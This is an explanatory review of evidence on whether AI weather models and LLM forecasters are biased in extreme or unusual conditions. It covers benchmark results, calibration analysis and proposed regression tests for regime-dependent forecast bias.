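*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* tests forecasts of record heat on land in 2022. It fixes the record thresholds in advance and scores every case, whether or not a record occurred. Three days ahead, the Brier score for heat records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's for Google's WeatherNext 2 and 21% better for WeatherGen, an operational version of the GenCast model. The physics-based ensemble also gave records too little probability, with 1.48 records occurring for every one it forecast. The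 ratio was 0.97 for WeatherNext 2 and about 0.95 for WeatherGen.

Evaluators can group cases by region and season without creating the forecaster's dilemma, because both are known when a forecast is made. Both AI models scored better than the physics-based ensemble in every region and season, but WeatherGen's advantage on records was only 1–2% in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes.

These results also depend on the reference data. ERA5 contains 622,799 record-breaking cases for 2022 and ECMWF's analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. The main results use ECMWF's analysis, on which the two AI models had received further training. Their advantage was inconsistent when tested against ERA5. The AI models did better again when tested against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which neither had trained on directly. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext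 2's Brier score was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's.

*Beyond the record* tested four AI ensembles on a coarser grid for the same year, with ERA5 as the reference. In two-day forecasts, all four had better threshold-weighted scores than the physics-based ensemble for heat records (by 18–34%) and cold records (by 34–41%). For wind records, three were better by 16–19%, and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

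The AI models' advantage for heat grew as the threshold rose above the old record, reaching 55–62% at two local standard deviations above it. One would expect the advantage to shrink if the models could not extrapolate. But only 28 cases reached that threshold, and the physics-based ensemble had forecast about eight times as many. The ensemble's climate differs somewhat from ERA5's, which may explain part of this excess. The gains also did not always come from predicting records better. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record occurred.

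Together, the two studies contradict the claim that AI weather models generally fail beyond local records, at least for temperature. Smaller biases could still exist in particular conditions, because errors that offset each other can produce a good ratio of observed to forecast records. A more precise test would group forecasts by their starting conditions, such as whether temperatures were already near the record, and compute the mean error in each group.

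### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

Weather that breaks a local record may still resemble weather from elsewhere in a model's training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested a harder case in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They retrained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 after removing every moment at which air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones, because stronger storms have lower pressure. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another after removing a random quarter that contained no strong cyclones. They trained each version five times.

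They then tested all versions on the 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa. Both comparison versions forecast the storms fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa, so its forecasts were about 10 hPa or more too high at the peak. When a forecast started a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. Its forecasts of ordinary weather were as good as the other versions', so an average score would not have revealed the problem.

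Sun and colleagues chose the storms by their outcomes, which may explain why even the comparison versions underestimated their strength. That choice cannot explain the gap between versions, because all were tested on the same storms and differed only in their training data. The gap also doesn't reflect a general tendency to underestimate storms, because the versions performed similarly on Category 1 and 2 storms. This is the clearest evidence that missing training data can cause a bias confined to extreme conditions.

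The problem was much smaller when the training data included strong cyclones from another ocean. Versions trained without strong cyclones from just one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, still forecast storms there to intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. Strong storms outside the tropics, which stayed in the training data, did not help, probably because they work differently. The model seems to need training examples of the same kind of event, but they can come from another region.

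*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Rainfall around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours, while the maximum in the training data for that area was 33 mm. GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model both forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. The training data contained many similar storms elsewhere with at least as much rain. When Sun and colleagues trained GraphCast further on data that capped rainfall in those storms at 30 mm, its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm.

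This experiment is less convincing than the one on cyclones. Capping the rainfall gave the model false examples in which such storms never brought more than 30 mm, whereas the cyclone experiment only withheld examples. The rainfall experiment still shows that what GraphCast learned about storms elsewhere affected its forecast for Dubai.

Newer models still have trouble predicting the strength of cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, studied 178 tropical cyclones, 53 of them from 2025. For the 41 storms from 2025 with enough usable tracks, the model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast location better than the physics-based ensemble about 90% of the time. But both this model and GenCast predicted peak winds that were too weak in forecasts up to several days ahead, while the physics-based ensemble's average bias stayed below 10%.

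The control is more informative here than HRES was for records, because all three systems produced ensembles and Chalumeau and colleagues measured the peak wind in each ensemble member. However, the reference winds came from ECMWF's own system, which may favour its ensemble. The AI models may also have inherited the bias from ERA5, in which peak cyclone winds are too weak. Even after further training on ECMWF's operational data, the models' storms were similar in strength to those in ERA5.

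Better training data may remove much of AI models' weakness in rare conditions. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on global weather data and a database of past cyclones. Its forecasts of the track, strength and size of storms from 2023 to 2025 were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day closer to the event.

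### Epidemics and traffic jams

Conditions can also be hard to forecast because they change quickly. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams, made one to four weeks ahead between August 2020 and December 2021. The teams used many kinds of models, not only machine learning. The study divided the period into phases by the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Forecasts were generally worst when cases were rising or falling quickly. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, ranges meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained fewer than half.

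Low coverage alone doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low, and a forecaster that reacts too slowly will make both errors during a wave. Suppose weekly cases run 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 3,000, 2,000, 1,000, and the forecaster always predicts this week's number for next week. The errors (actual minus predicted) are +1,000, +1,000, 0, −1,000 and −1,000. Their mean is zero, although every forecast is too low while cases rise and too high while they fall.

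To test for this bias, an evaluator could define the phases of an epidemic by how much reported cases grew over the previous two weeks. Labelling peaks in hindsight would select weeks in which growth stopped, so even good forecasts would tend to look too high.

*Time-series foundation models* are large neural networks that learn from many data series and then forecast new ones without further training. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on two traffic speed datasets. The mean absolute error was about 3 mph overall but reached 11 mph in transitions between free-flowing and congested traffic. Ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained as few as 55% in transitions. A simple baseline that sampled past speeds from the same sensor produced ranges that contained more of the outcomes in transitions,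 but its errors were much larger overall.

Errors this large can occur without bias. In a transition, traffic will soon be either fast or slow. If 60 mph and 20 mph are equally likely, the correct mean forecast is 40 mph, which will be wrong by 20 mph either way. The narrow ranges are a clearer fault if the transition was already visible at forecast time. If an evaluator identifies transitions from speeds measured afterwards, even good ranges will appear to fail too often.

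Benchmarks for these models are also a poor measure of how they perform on unfamiliar data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites Meyer and colleagues (2025), who found that only about 6% of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 such models were absent from every model's training data. A model may therefore do well on a rare event because it saw that event in training. *Foundation or Formula?* avoids this problem by testing on newly simulated series.

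### How training can cause these errors

Training on squared error rewards a model for forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to drop 60 mm of rain on either of two neighbouring towns, and will leave the other dry. A forecast of 60 mm for one town and none for the other is either perfect or wrong by 60 mm in both, so its expected total squared error is 0.5 × (60² + 60²) = 3,600. A forecast of 30 mm for each town always has a total squared error of 30² + 30² = 1,800. The model therefore does better by forecasting 30 mm for both towns, even though neither can get that amount.

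This smoothing is unbiased here, because 30 mm is the correct mean for each town, but it becomes a bias if the model smooths more than the uncertainty justifies. Neural networks tend to learn large-scale patterns more easily than small-scale ones, and Sun and colleagues think this is largely why Fuxi forecast about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead.

Rare conditions also have little influence on training. A bias of 3 in 1% of cases adds only 0.01 × 3² = 0.09 to the average squared error. If correcting it would raise the squared error in every other case by 0.1, training will leave the bias in place.

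Many training methods also penalise large adjustments, to stop the model from fitting noise. Suppose outcomes are normally zero but average 3 in turmoil, and the model learns an adjustment θ for turmoil by minimising

Σ(y − θ)² + λθ²,

where the sum runs over the n turmoil cases in the training data and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

θ = n / (n + λ) × (mean outcome in turmoil).

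With λ = 50 and 1,000 turmoil cases, the model learns 95% of the adjustment on average. With 10 cases it learns only a sixth, so it forecasts 0.5 instead of 3, and its expected error in turmoil is +2.5. Unlike the smoothed rain forecast, this is a real conditional bias, and regressing the errors on a turmoil indicator would reveal it. A pull towards the average can also make forecasts too high in calm conditions, and most of the biases that Chagas and colleagues found in volatility models were in that direction.

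Training data doesn't determine what a model should forecast outside the range the data covers. Suppose electricity demand rises steadily with temperature up to 35°C, the highest temperature in the data. A decision tree forecasts the same demand at 40°C as at 35°C, while a linear regression forecasts a further rise. Both may fit the past equally well. If demand keeps rising, the tree's forecast is too low. If demand levels off because every air conditioner is already running at 35°C, the regression's forecast is too high. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the lack of data alone whether a model's forecasts will be too high or too low.

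## What do the averages of LLM forecasting benchmarks hide?

AI weather models have made millions of forecasts of the same few quantities. LLM forecasters have answered far fewer questions, on subjects from elections to petrol prices, and most of the evidence on their accuracy is averaged across these subjects.

### Three benchmarks

ForecastBench, FutureEval and Prophet Arena all ask about events that have not happened yet, so a model can't have read the answers during training.

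The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench takes "market" questions from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and generates "dataset" questions from templates, using regularly updated data on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. It grades forecasters by Brier score. The human standard is the median forecast of a group of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. They last took part in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate statistically to compare them with models that answer newer questions.

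The platform Metaculus runs FutureEval. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) lists its three parts: a leaderboard of models, tournaments for bots (automated forecasters built on LLMs) and human comparisons. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them without the bots seeing their forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only questions that the professionals had not answered, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the choice. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and scored each shared question as

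100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it).

If the bots gave the outcome 60% and the professionals 50%, the bots' score is +18.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that adds 20 events a day from prediction markets, chosen for popularity, variety and how often they recur. Every model receives the same news search results and current market prices. The benchmark reports Brier scores, calibration and the return from betting a dollar on each forecast. Its human baseline is the market price, which reflects the bets of many people.

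### Level with the best people

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for a difference was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, had still found superforecasters ahead of every model.

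*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). That gap is like the bots giving the actual outcome a probability of 49.9% when the professionals gave it 50%. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, which is like 41% against 50%. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the summer result is compatible with a true lead of about six points for either side.

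Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with a human record that ends in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but the institute that runs ForecastBench accepts that its own extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

Parity is also harder to interpret when forecasters can see the market price. Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. On market questions, 442 had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had clearly beaten it after a correction for multiple tests. A forecaster that just repeated the price would therefore rank high but inherit any bias in the market. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an analysis of about a million questions on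 four platforms found that collective forecasts generally matched event rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### Differences that cancel

In spring 2026 the professionals led by 1.25 points, which is also well within the range of chance. They did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bots trailed by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.0 on multiple-choice ones, but led by 3.5 on numerical ones. There were only nine multiple-choice and 27 numerical questions, so these differences could easily be luck.

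Metaculus also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within a question's stated bounds. This rule, which applies to people too, prevents extremely bad scores, but it also keeps the bots' worst numerical forecasts out of the average.

Prophet Arena shows a clearer reversal. Some models had better Brier scores than the market when they forecast far ahead, but the market did better in the final hours, when prices reacted faster to news. The overall scores, 0.184 for GPT-5 and 0.187 for the market, are nearly equal and don't reveal this reversal.

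A weakness in unusual conditions could disappear from the average in the same way.

### Rare events hardly move the average

Even without any cancelling, a pooled Brier score gives little weight to rare events. A forecaster who always reports the correct base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for events with even odds but only 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a benchmark with 50 questions of each kind:

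| Forecaster | 5% events | 50% events | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the base rates | 0.0475 | 0.25 | 0.149 |
| Foresees every rare event | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Is better only on even-odds events | 0.0475 | 0.15 | 0.099 |

The second forecaster has perfect foresight about rare events, which is nearly impossible, but still scores worse than the third, who has no special knowledge of them. If the events have a 1% chance, perfect foresight improves the score on those questions by only 0.0099. Working out which half of the even-odds questions have a true chance of 40% and which half 60% improves the score on those questions slightly more, by 0.01.

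Bias on rare events is equally hard to see. In this benchmark, predicting 10% for every event that has a 5% chance worsens the pooled score by 0.00125, well within the 95% interval of ±0.006 around GPT-5's score in Prophet Arena.

Paleka and colleagues recommend also reporting calibration and a logarithmic score. FutureEval's score is logarithmic, so it is more sensitive to small probabilities. Suppose an event has a 5% chance, and the professionals forecast 5% while the bots forecast 1%. The bots gain 4 points if the event does not happen and lose 161 if it does, for an expected loss of about 4 points per question. But in a season with 20 independent questions like this, there is a 36% chance that none of the events happens, and then the overconfident bots beat the professionals on all 20.

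### What the questions are about

Prophet Arena's published sample contains 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025. Sports account for 76% of them, entertainment for 8%, politics for 7% and everything else for 9%. This mix reflects what the prediction market Kalshi offers. Yang and colleagues found similar results when they weighted the topics more evenly, which is good evidence that sports alone did not produce the results. But the sample contains no financial crisis, so reweighting its roughly 120 "other" events can't show how the forecasters would perform in one.

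ForecastBench had a different imbalance early on. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count in which 3,220 of its 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflict, and many of those asked whether violence would increase in some region. A source's share of the available questions may differ from its weight in the final score. The institute planned to update the dataset questions in autumn 2026.

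The mix of questions matters because forecasting ability seems to vary by topic. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested four models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 25 questions in each of six topics. Without access to news, GPT-5's Brier score ranged from 0.14 in geopolitics to 0.28 in sports. Some of that range is due to chance, and some probably reflects differences in question difficulty rather than skill. For example, if nine in ten geopolitical questions resolve "no", a forecaster who always says 10% scores 0.09.

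Giving GPT-5 ten news snippets per question improved its score in finance from 0.26 to 0.23 but worsened it in entertainment from 0.24 to 0.27. Karkar and Chopra describe cases in which headlines misled a model. In one, a model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after reading that such a rise was likely. If models generally lean towards dramatic headlines, the bias would be largest in turmoil, when such headlines are more common. A few chosen examples can't show that models have this bias, but an evaluator could test this specific hypothesis.

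The same study shows why published scores need checking. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If each probability had been on the same side of 50% as the model's answer, correct answers would have scored at most 0.25 and wrong ones at most 1, so the average could not have exceeded 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The model must sometimes have given its confidence in a "no" answer, which was scored as the probability of "yes".

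### Six months of one economy

Live questions prevent models from remembering the answers, but the evaluator can't choose the conditions during the test period. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LiveMacroEval, which asks LLM agents for *nowcasts*, estimates of an economic indicator for the current or latest period before its official release. Four agents with web search, running on models from 2025, produced hourly nowcasts of 16 US indicators for six months.

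The main score weights each indicator by how strongly surprises in it usually move share prices. For each release, the agent's nowcast minus the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg implies a movement in share prices. If SS is the sum of squared differences between implied and actual movements, the score is

(SS of consensus − SS of agent) / (SS of consensus + SS of agent).

A score of zero means the agent did as well as the consensus. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5, tied with the consensus. As a group, the agents were roughly comparable to the professionals, although results varied widely by indicator.

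An agent that always repeated the consensus would score exactly zero, so an agent that ties with the consensus could have every bias the economists have. Zhao and colleagues ran three tests for copying and found no sign of it. But agents that reach their own estimates from the same public information could still share the economists' biases.

Six months of data also contain only about six releases of each monthly indicator, and all 16 indicators describe the same economy in one phase. In the 96 quarters of US growth that Fossati studied, three recessions covered 14 quarters. If the recessions were well separated, about 17 of the 95 possible two-quarter windows included part of one, so a half-year test chosen at random would have missed recessions about four times in five. Running more agents or asking them every minute would not make such a test more likely to include a recession.

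If a crisis falls within the window, the same shock affects all its questions, so many of them may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. Paleka and colleagues describe a related problem with rankings. Suppose every question in a benchmark depends on an election with even odds. A forecaster who answers 50% each time scores 0.25 whoever wins. One who answers as if a particular candidate were certain to win has a worse expected score, 0.5, but an even chance of a perfect score and first place. A leaderboard for one period can therefore favour overconfidence, which a second period with a different shock would tend to expose.

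### Calibration near 0% and 100%

The published results on low and high probabilities are mostly from 2025 models and may not describe current ones. In Prophet Arena, OpenAI's o3 was the best-calibrated model and almost always right when it gave probabilities below 10% or above 90%. But the models could see market prices, and the 1,367 events contained 72,136 yes-or-no propositions, about 53 per event. Many of these were presumably long shots, such as weak teams winning a championship. Good calibration on them is weak evidence of good calibration on rare events in unusual conditions.

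Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports a much worse result on 300 Kalshi questions from a 46-day period, without news or prices. When GPT-5.2 gave numbers above 90%, the event happened only 34% of the time. Nel calls this severe overconfidence, but GPT-5.2 seems to have often answered "no" and reported its confidence in that answer, although the prompt asked for the probability of "yes". It gave a number above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. If those numbers were all probabilities of "yes", its accuracy would have been about 40%, because 40% of the questions resolved "yes". Its accuracy was 65%, so many of the numbers must have been its confidence in "no". Three of the other four models show the same mismatch between their numbers and their accuracy.

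The exception is Claude Opus 4.5, whose stated probabilities imply an accuracy of 66%, close to the reported 69%. Of the 36 events it gave about a 5% chance on average, 7 happened, compared with about 2 if it were well calibrated. Of the 20 it gave about 95%, 14 happened instead of 19. This suggests it is overconfident at both high and low probabilities, but the evidence is only a few questions from one short period.

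There is less public evidence for current models. Neither the July ForecastBench announcement nor the main findings of FutureEval's spring report gives calibration at low or high probabilities. In 2026, Qin and Andriushchenko collected ranges for numerical quantities from 11 LLMs. The ranges missed the true value too often, but they don't show how well the models estimate the chances of events. The institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

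Calibration figures should also be reported with a score such as the Brier score, because a forecaster who knows more can look worse calibrated. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election with 100 candidates. A forecaster who gives each candidate 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five favourites wins, which is 20% of them rather than the forecast 10%, so the second forecaster looks worse calibrated. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks them correctly, at 0.0085 for the second forecaster and 0.0099 for the first.

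### How much a good average rules out

There is a reasonable case for trusting good averages, because a benchmark with hundreds of questions on many subjects will include some surprises, and a forecaster that fails badly in unusual conditions should lose points on them. If each of 500 independent questions has a 1% chance of falling in unusual conditions, the chance that none does is below 1%.

The formula from multicalibration gives a more exact limit on the size of a bias, because a bias of b in a share π of cases worsens the expected Brier score by at least πb². If an evaluator knew that a model's score was within 0.006 of the best possible, about the margin of error in Prophet Arena, then a bias affecting half of all questions could be no larger than √(0.006/0.5), or 11 percentage points. A bias affecting 5% of questions could be as large as 35 points, and one affecting 1% could be as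 large as 77 points. In practice nobody knows the best possible score, and matching superforecasters or a market is a weaker guarantee because they may be biased too.

Good averages are strong evidence against large, widespread biases. They are also some evidence about how a forecaster handles local surprises, such as a strike or an upset in a cup final, because these occur separately and any large set of questions will include some. They are much weaker evidence about conditions that affect everything at once, such as a global crisis, because even a large set of questions may come from a period without one.

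Forecasts of AI progress may be a real case of bias hidden by good averages. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that both have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI then solved one. Even with a calibrated forecaster, about one in 20 events given a 5% chance will happen, so this case proves little by itself. Repeated errors in the same direction are better evidence, though many of the same surprises affect all forecasts of AI progress made in the same year. Alexander also notes that some experts do not think there is a problem.

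## How can the econometric tests be applied to LLM forecasts?

The econometric tests need only forecasts, outcomes and conditions known at forecast time, so an evaluator can run them on an LLM without knowing how it works inside. Collecting a suitable record is harder. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Before collecting forecasts, the evaluator writes down the state variables, regimes, prompts and tests, and calculates the smallest bias that the expected number of unusual cases could reveal.
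2. When a question opens, the evaluator saves the state variables, any market price or human forecast, and a label for the event that will decide the answer.
3. The model states a probability or several quantiles. The evaluator saves the model version, the prompt and everything the model read.
4. Once the outcomes are known, the evaluator fits a regression with regime terms, using standard errors that allow for shared events.
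5. The evaluator compares the model's bias in each regime with that of the market or the human forecasters.
6. The evaluator reports an estimate and a confidence interval for every regime on the original list.

### Choosing state variables for a question

A study of a central bank can use one state variable for one series, but a benchmark that mixes elections, prices and epidemics needs variables that apply to many kinds of questions. The table gives four candidates with invented examples.

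| State variable | Example |
|---|---|
| Market volatility | Volatility implied by share options is in the top tenth of the past ten years |
| Distance from history | Inflation is 6%, against a 20-year mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 1.5, so the distance is 2.3 |
| Recent news shock | The latest jobs figure missed economists' consensus by three times the usual amount |
| Base rate | The central bank cut interest rates at 3 of its last 60 meetings, or 5% |

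Market volatility is the same for every question asked on a given day, so a thousand questions from one turbulent month cover only one episode. Distance from history and the base rate differ between questions, so an evaluator can use them to compare unusual and ordinary questions from the same week, when many of the same shocks affect both.

For questions with a prediction market, a forecast of how much the price will move could serve as another state variable. *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026) forecasts the size of the next hour's price movement, and points out that a price shows what traders believe but not how likely that belief is to change.

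The evaluator should save the figures as first published, because statistics offices revise them. The evaluator should also never define a regime using data from after the forecast. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) counts a year as a bear market if the return over that whole year was −20% or worse, and finds LLM strategies too aggressive in such years. Nobody could have known the label in January, so even a sensible investor who held shares would look too aggressive. In *Regime-aware financial volatility forecasting via in-context learning*, Asaad, Mohajer Hamidi and Bereyhi (2026) sort their training examples by the next day's volatility, but at forecast time they estimate the regime from recent volatility. Only the label based on recent volatility is suitable for a test of bias.

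The mix of questions may also change with the regime, for example if a benchmark includes more questions about banks during a banking crisis. *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMs' calibration bias as varying across domains and question types. The regression should therefore include a term for each domain, because otherwise a weakness on finance questions could be mistaken for a weakness during turmoil.

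### A regression for yes-or-no questions

The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression has a counterpart for probabilities. It uses *log-odds*, defined as

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is 0 for a probability of 50%, −1.39 for 20% and +1.39 for 80%. Let Y be 1 if the event happens, p the forecast, and S a state variable that is 1 in the unusual regime and 0 otherwise. The regression is

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b·logit(p) + S·(c + d·logit(p)).

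If the forecasts are calibrated in both regimes, a = c = d = 0 and b = 1.

| Coefficient | What a departure from the null means |
|---|---|
| a | In ordinary conditions, events happen more often (a > 0) or less often (a < 0) than a forecast of 50% implies |
| b | In ordinary conditions, forecasts are too extreme (b < 1) or too close to 50% (b > 1) |
| c | The shift in log-odds is different in the unusual regime |
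| d | The slope is different in the unusual regime, so forecasts are more overconfident there (d < 0) or less so (d > 0) |

Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so the evaluator has to set limits in advance, such as 0.1% and 99.9%.

Here is an invented data set of 900 questions, each asking whether something will get worse. The model always answers 20% or 80%.

| Conditions | Forecast | Questions | Events | Frequency |
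|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 400 | 70 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary | 80% | 400 | 315 | 78.75% |
| Turmoil | 20% | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Turmoil | 80% | 50 | 45 | 90% |

Across the two regimes combined, 90 of the 450 events forecast at 20% happened, as did 360 of the 450 forecast at 80%. The forecasts are therefore perfectly calibrated overall, and a regression without regime terms gives exactly a = 0 and b = 1.

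With only two forecast values in each regime, the fitted line passes through both observed frequencies, so the coefficients can be worked out by hand. In turmoil, the log-odds of the frequencies are −0.41 and +2.20. Their midpoint, 0.90, is the intercept. The slope is their difference divided by the difference between the forecasts' log-odds, or 2.60/2.77 = 0.94. In ordinary conditions, the same calculation gives an intercept of −0.12 and a slope of 1.03. Therefore

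a = −0.12, b = 1.03, c = 0.90 + 0.12 = 1.02, d = 0.94 − 1.03 = −0.09.

If the questions are independent, the standard errors are 0.29 for c and 0.21 for d. The evidence therefore points to a shift. In turmoil the model gives too little probability to bad news, and a forecast of 50% would correspond to a true chance of about 71%.

The evaluator can test all four coefficients together with a *likelihood-ratio statistic*, which is twice the gain in log-likelihood from replacing the null values with the fitted ones. Here the statistic is 16.1, above the 5% critical value of 9.49 for four restrictions. The 100 turmoil questions contribute 14.1 of the 16.1.

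The slope term can reveal a fault that mean errors miss. Suppose that in turmoil, 20 of the 50 events forecast at 20% had happened, and 30 of the 50 forecast at 80%. The mean error in turmoil would be zero, but the slope would be only 0.29, a sign of severe overconfidence.

The wording of the questions affects a and c. If an evaluator turns "Will unemployment rise?" into "Will unemployment not rise?", the forecast, the outcome and the sign of the intercept all flip. Reversing a random half of the questions in the example would reduce the expected turmoil frequencies to 25% and 75%, and the test statistic to about 1.7. The evaluator should therefore decide what "yes" means, such as a worse outcome or a larger change, before comparing questions. *OptimismBench* (2026), which tests whether LLMs favour positive outcomes, notes that the usual calibration error ignores signs. A model with an error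 of 5 points could therefore be optimistic, pessimistic or neither.

Researchers have already fitted intercepts and slopes of this kind to prediction-market prices. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) estimates them separately by domain and time to resolution, and finds that prices in political markets are often too close to 50%. With its illustrative slope of 1.83 and an intercept of zero, a price of 70% corresponds to a true chance of about 82%.

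### Quantiles for numerical questions

For a numerical question, the evaluator could ask the LLM for the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles. The median helps distinguish forecasts that are too low from ranges that are too narrow. More extreme quantiles give little information about rare conditions, because even 100 unusual questions should produce only about one outcome above a correct 99% quantile.

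LLMs also seem to handle extreme confidence levels badly. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked several models for 99% ranges on estimation questions, and the ranges contained the truth only 65% of the time on average. Those questions were not forecasts, but Qin and Andriushchenko found that ranges were too narrow in forecasting too. If a model's ranges are too narrow everywhere, the test should check whether they are worse in the unusual regime than elsewhere.

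Suppose outcomes are normally distributed and the evaluator has 100 turmoil questions. The table shows the expected counts for three forecasters.

| Forecaster | Below 10% quantile | Above median | Above 90% quantile | Inside 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 50 | 10 | 80 |
| Forecasts too low | 2 | 77 | 30 | 68 |
| Ranges too narrow | 16 | 50 | 16 | 68 |

The last two forecasters have the same coverage but different faults. The evaluator can tell these faults apart by counting misses above and below the interval separately. To test one quantile, the evaluator can run a dynamic quantile test with a constant and S as the explanatory variables. If all questions use the same units, the augmented quantile regression of Fosten and colleagues also works, with S as the added variable.

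Qin and Andriushchenko's benchmark sorts numerical questions in two ways, only one of which avoids the forecaster's dilemma. The first is by the size of the true value. Most models' 90% ranges contained over 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but fewer than 65% of those above 100,000. This split uses the outcome, so the dilemma applies. Sorting by the latest known value would avoid it. The second is by how many rounds of news search the agent made, which is known before the outcome. Coverage fell from about 86% after one round to 65% after five. The agents' search behaviour therefore predicted how often their ranges would miss the true value, although part of the pattern may come from differences between the models, whose results were pooled.

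### Mixed scales, shared events and changing models

An error of 2 means something different for inflation and for a share index. Zhao and colleagues put economic indicators on a common scale by dividing each surprise by the historical spread of surprises in that indicator. An evaluator can do the same with forecast errors. For positive quantities that range from single digits to millions, Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms, so that being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for small and large quantities. Tests of breaches need no rescaling. Any divisor must be known at forecast time, because dividing by the true value would make the scaling depend on the outcome.

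One event often decides several questions, so their outcomes are not independent. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) started with 7,913 yes-or-no markets that covered only 1,916 events. *Foresight Arena* (2026), another benchmark built on prediction markets, lists as a limitation that its standard errors assume independent outcomes. The likelihood-ratio test above makes the same assumption. To account for shared events, the evaluator can cluster standard errors by event or resample whole events, and should also group separate events if a single crisis drives them.

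A model may be updated during a long test. If the old version answers all the questions from calm periods and the new version answers all those from turmoil, no regression can separate the effect of turmoil from the effect of the update. The evaluator can avoid this by keeping the old version running alongside the new one, or by testing a model whose weights are public and fixed. If several versions each answered questions in both regimes, the regression can account for differences between versions by giving each its own intercept and slope.

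Answers also vary from run to run. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that single forecasts are unstable and that averaging many is essential for good performance. Random variation in p pushes the slope b below 1, much as measurement error does in ordinary regression. If the stable part of the log-odds has a variance of 1 and each run adds noise with a variance of 0.25, the slope falls to roughly 1/1.25 = 0.8. If the noise variance rises to 1 in turmoil, the slope there is about 0.5. Averaging the log-odds of five runs raises the two slopes to about 0.95 and 0.83. An evaluator should test whatever users receive, whether a single answer or an average, and count each question once.

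Seemingly harmless changes to a prompt can also affect forecasts. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) found that some of Qwen3 Instruct's growth forecasts depended on the month given as today's date, even when the economic data in the prompt stayed the same. An evaluator can therefore choose several prompts in advance and check whether the regime effect appears with all of them.

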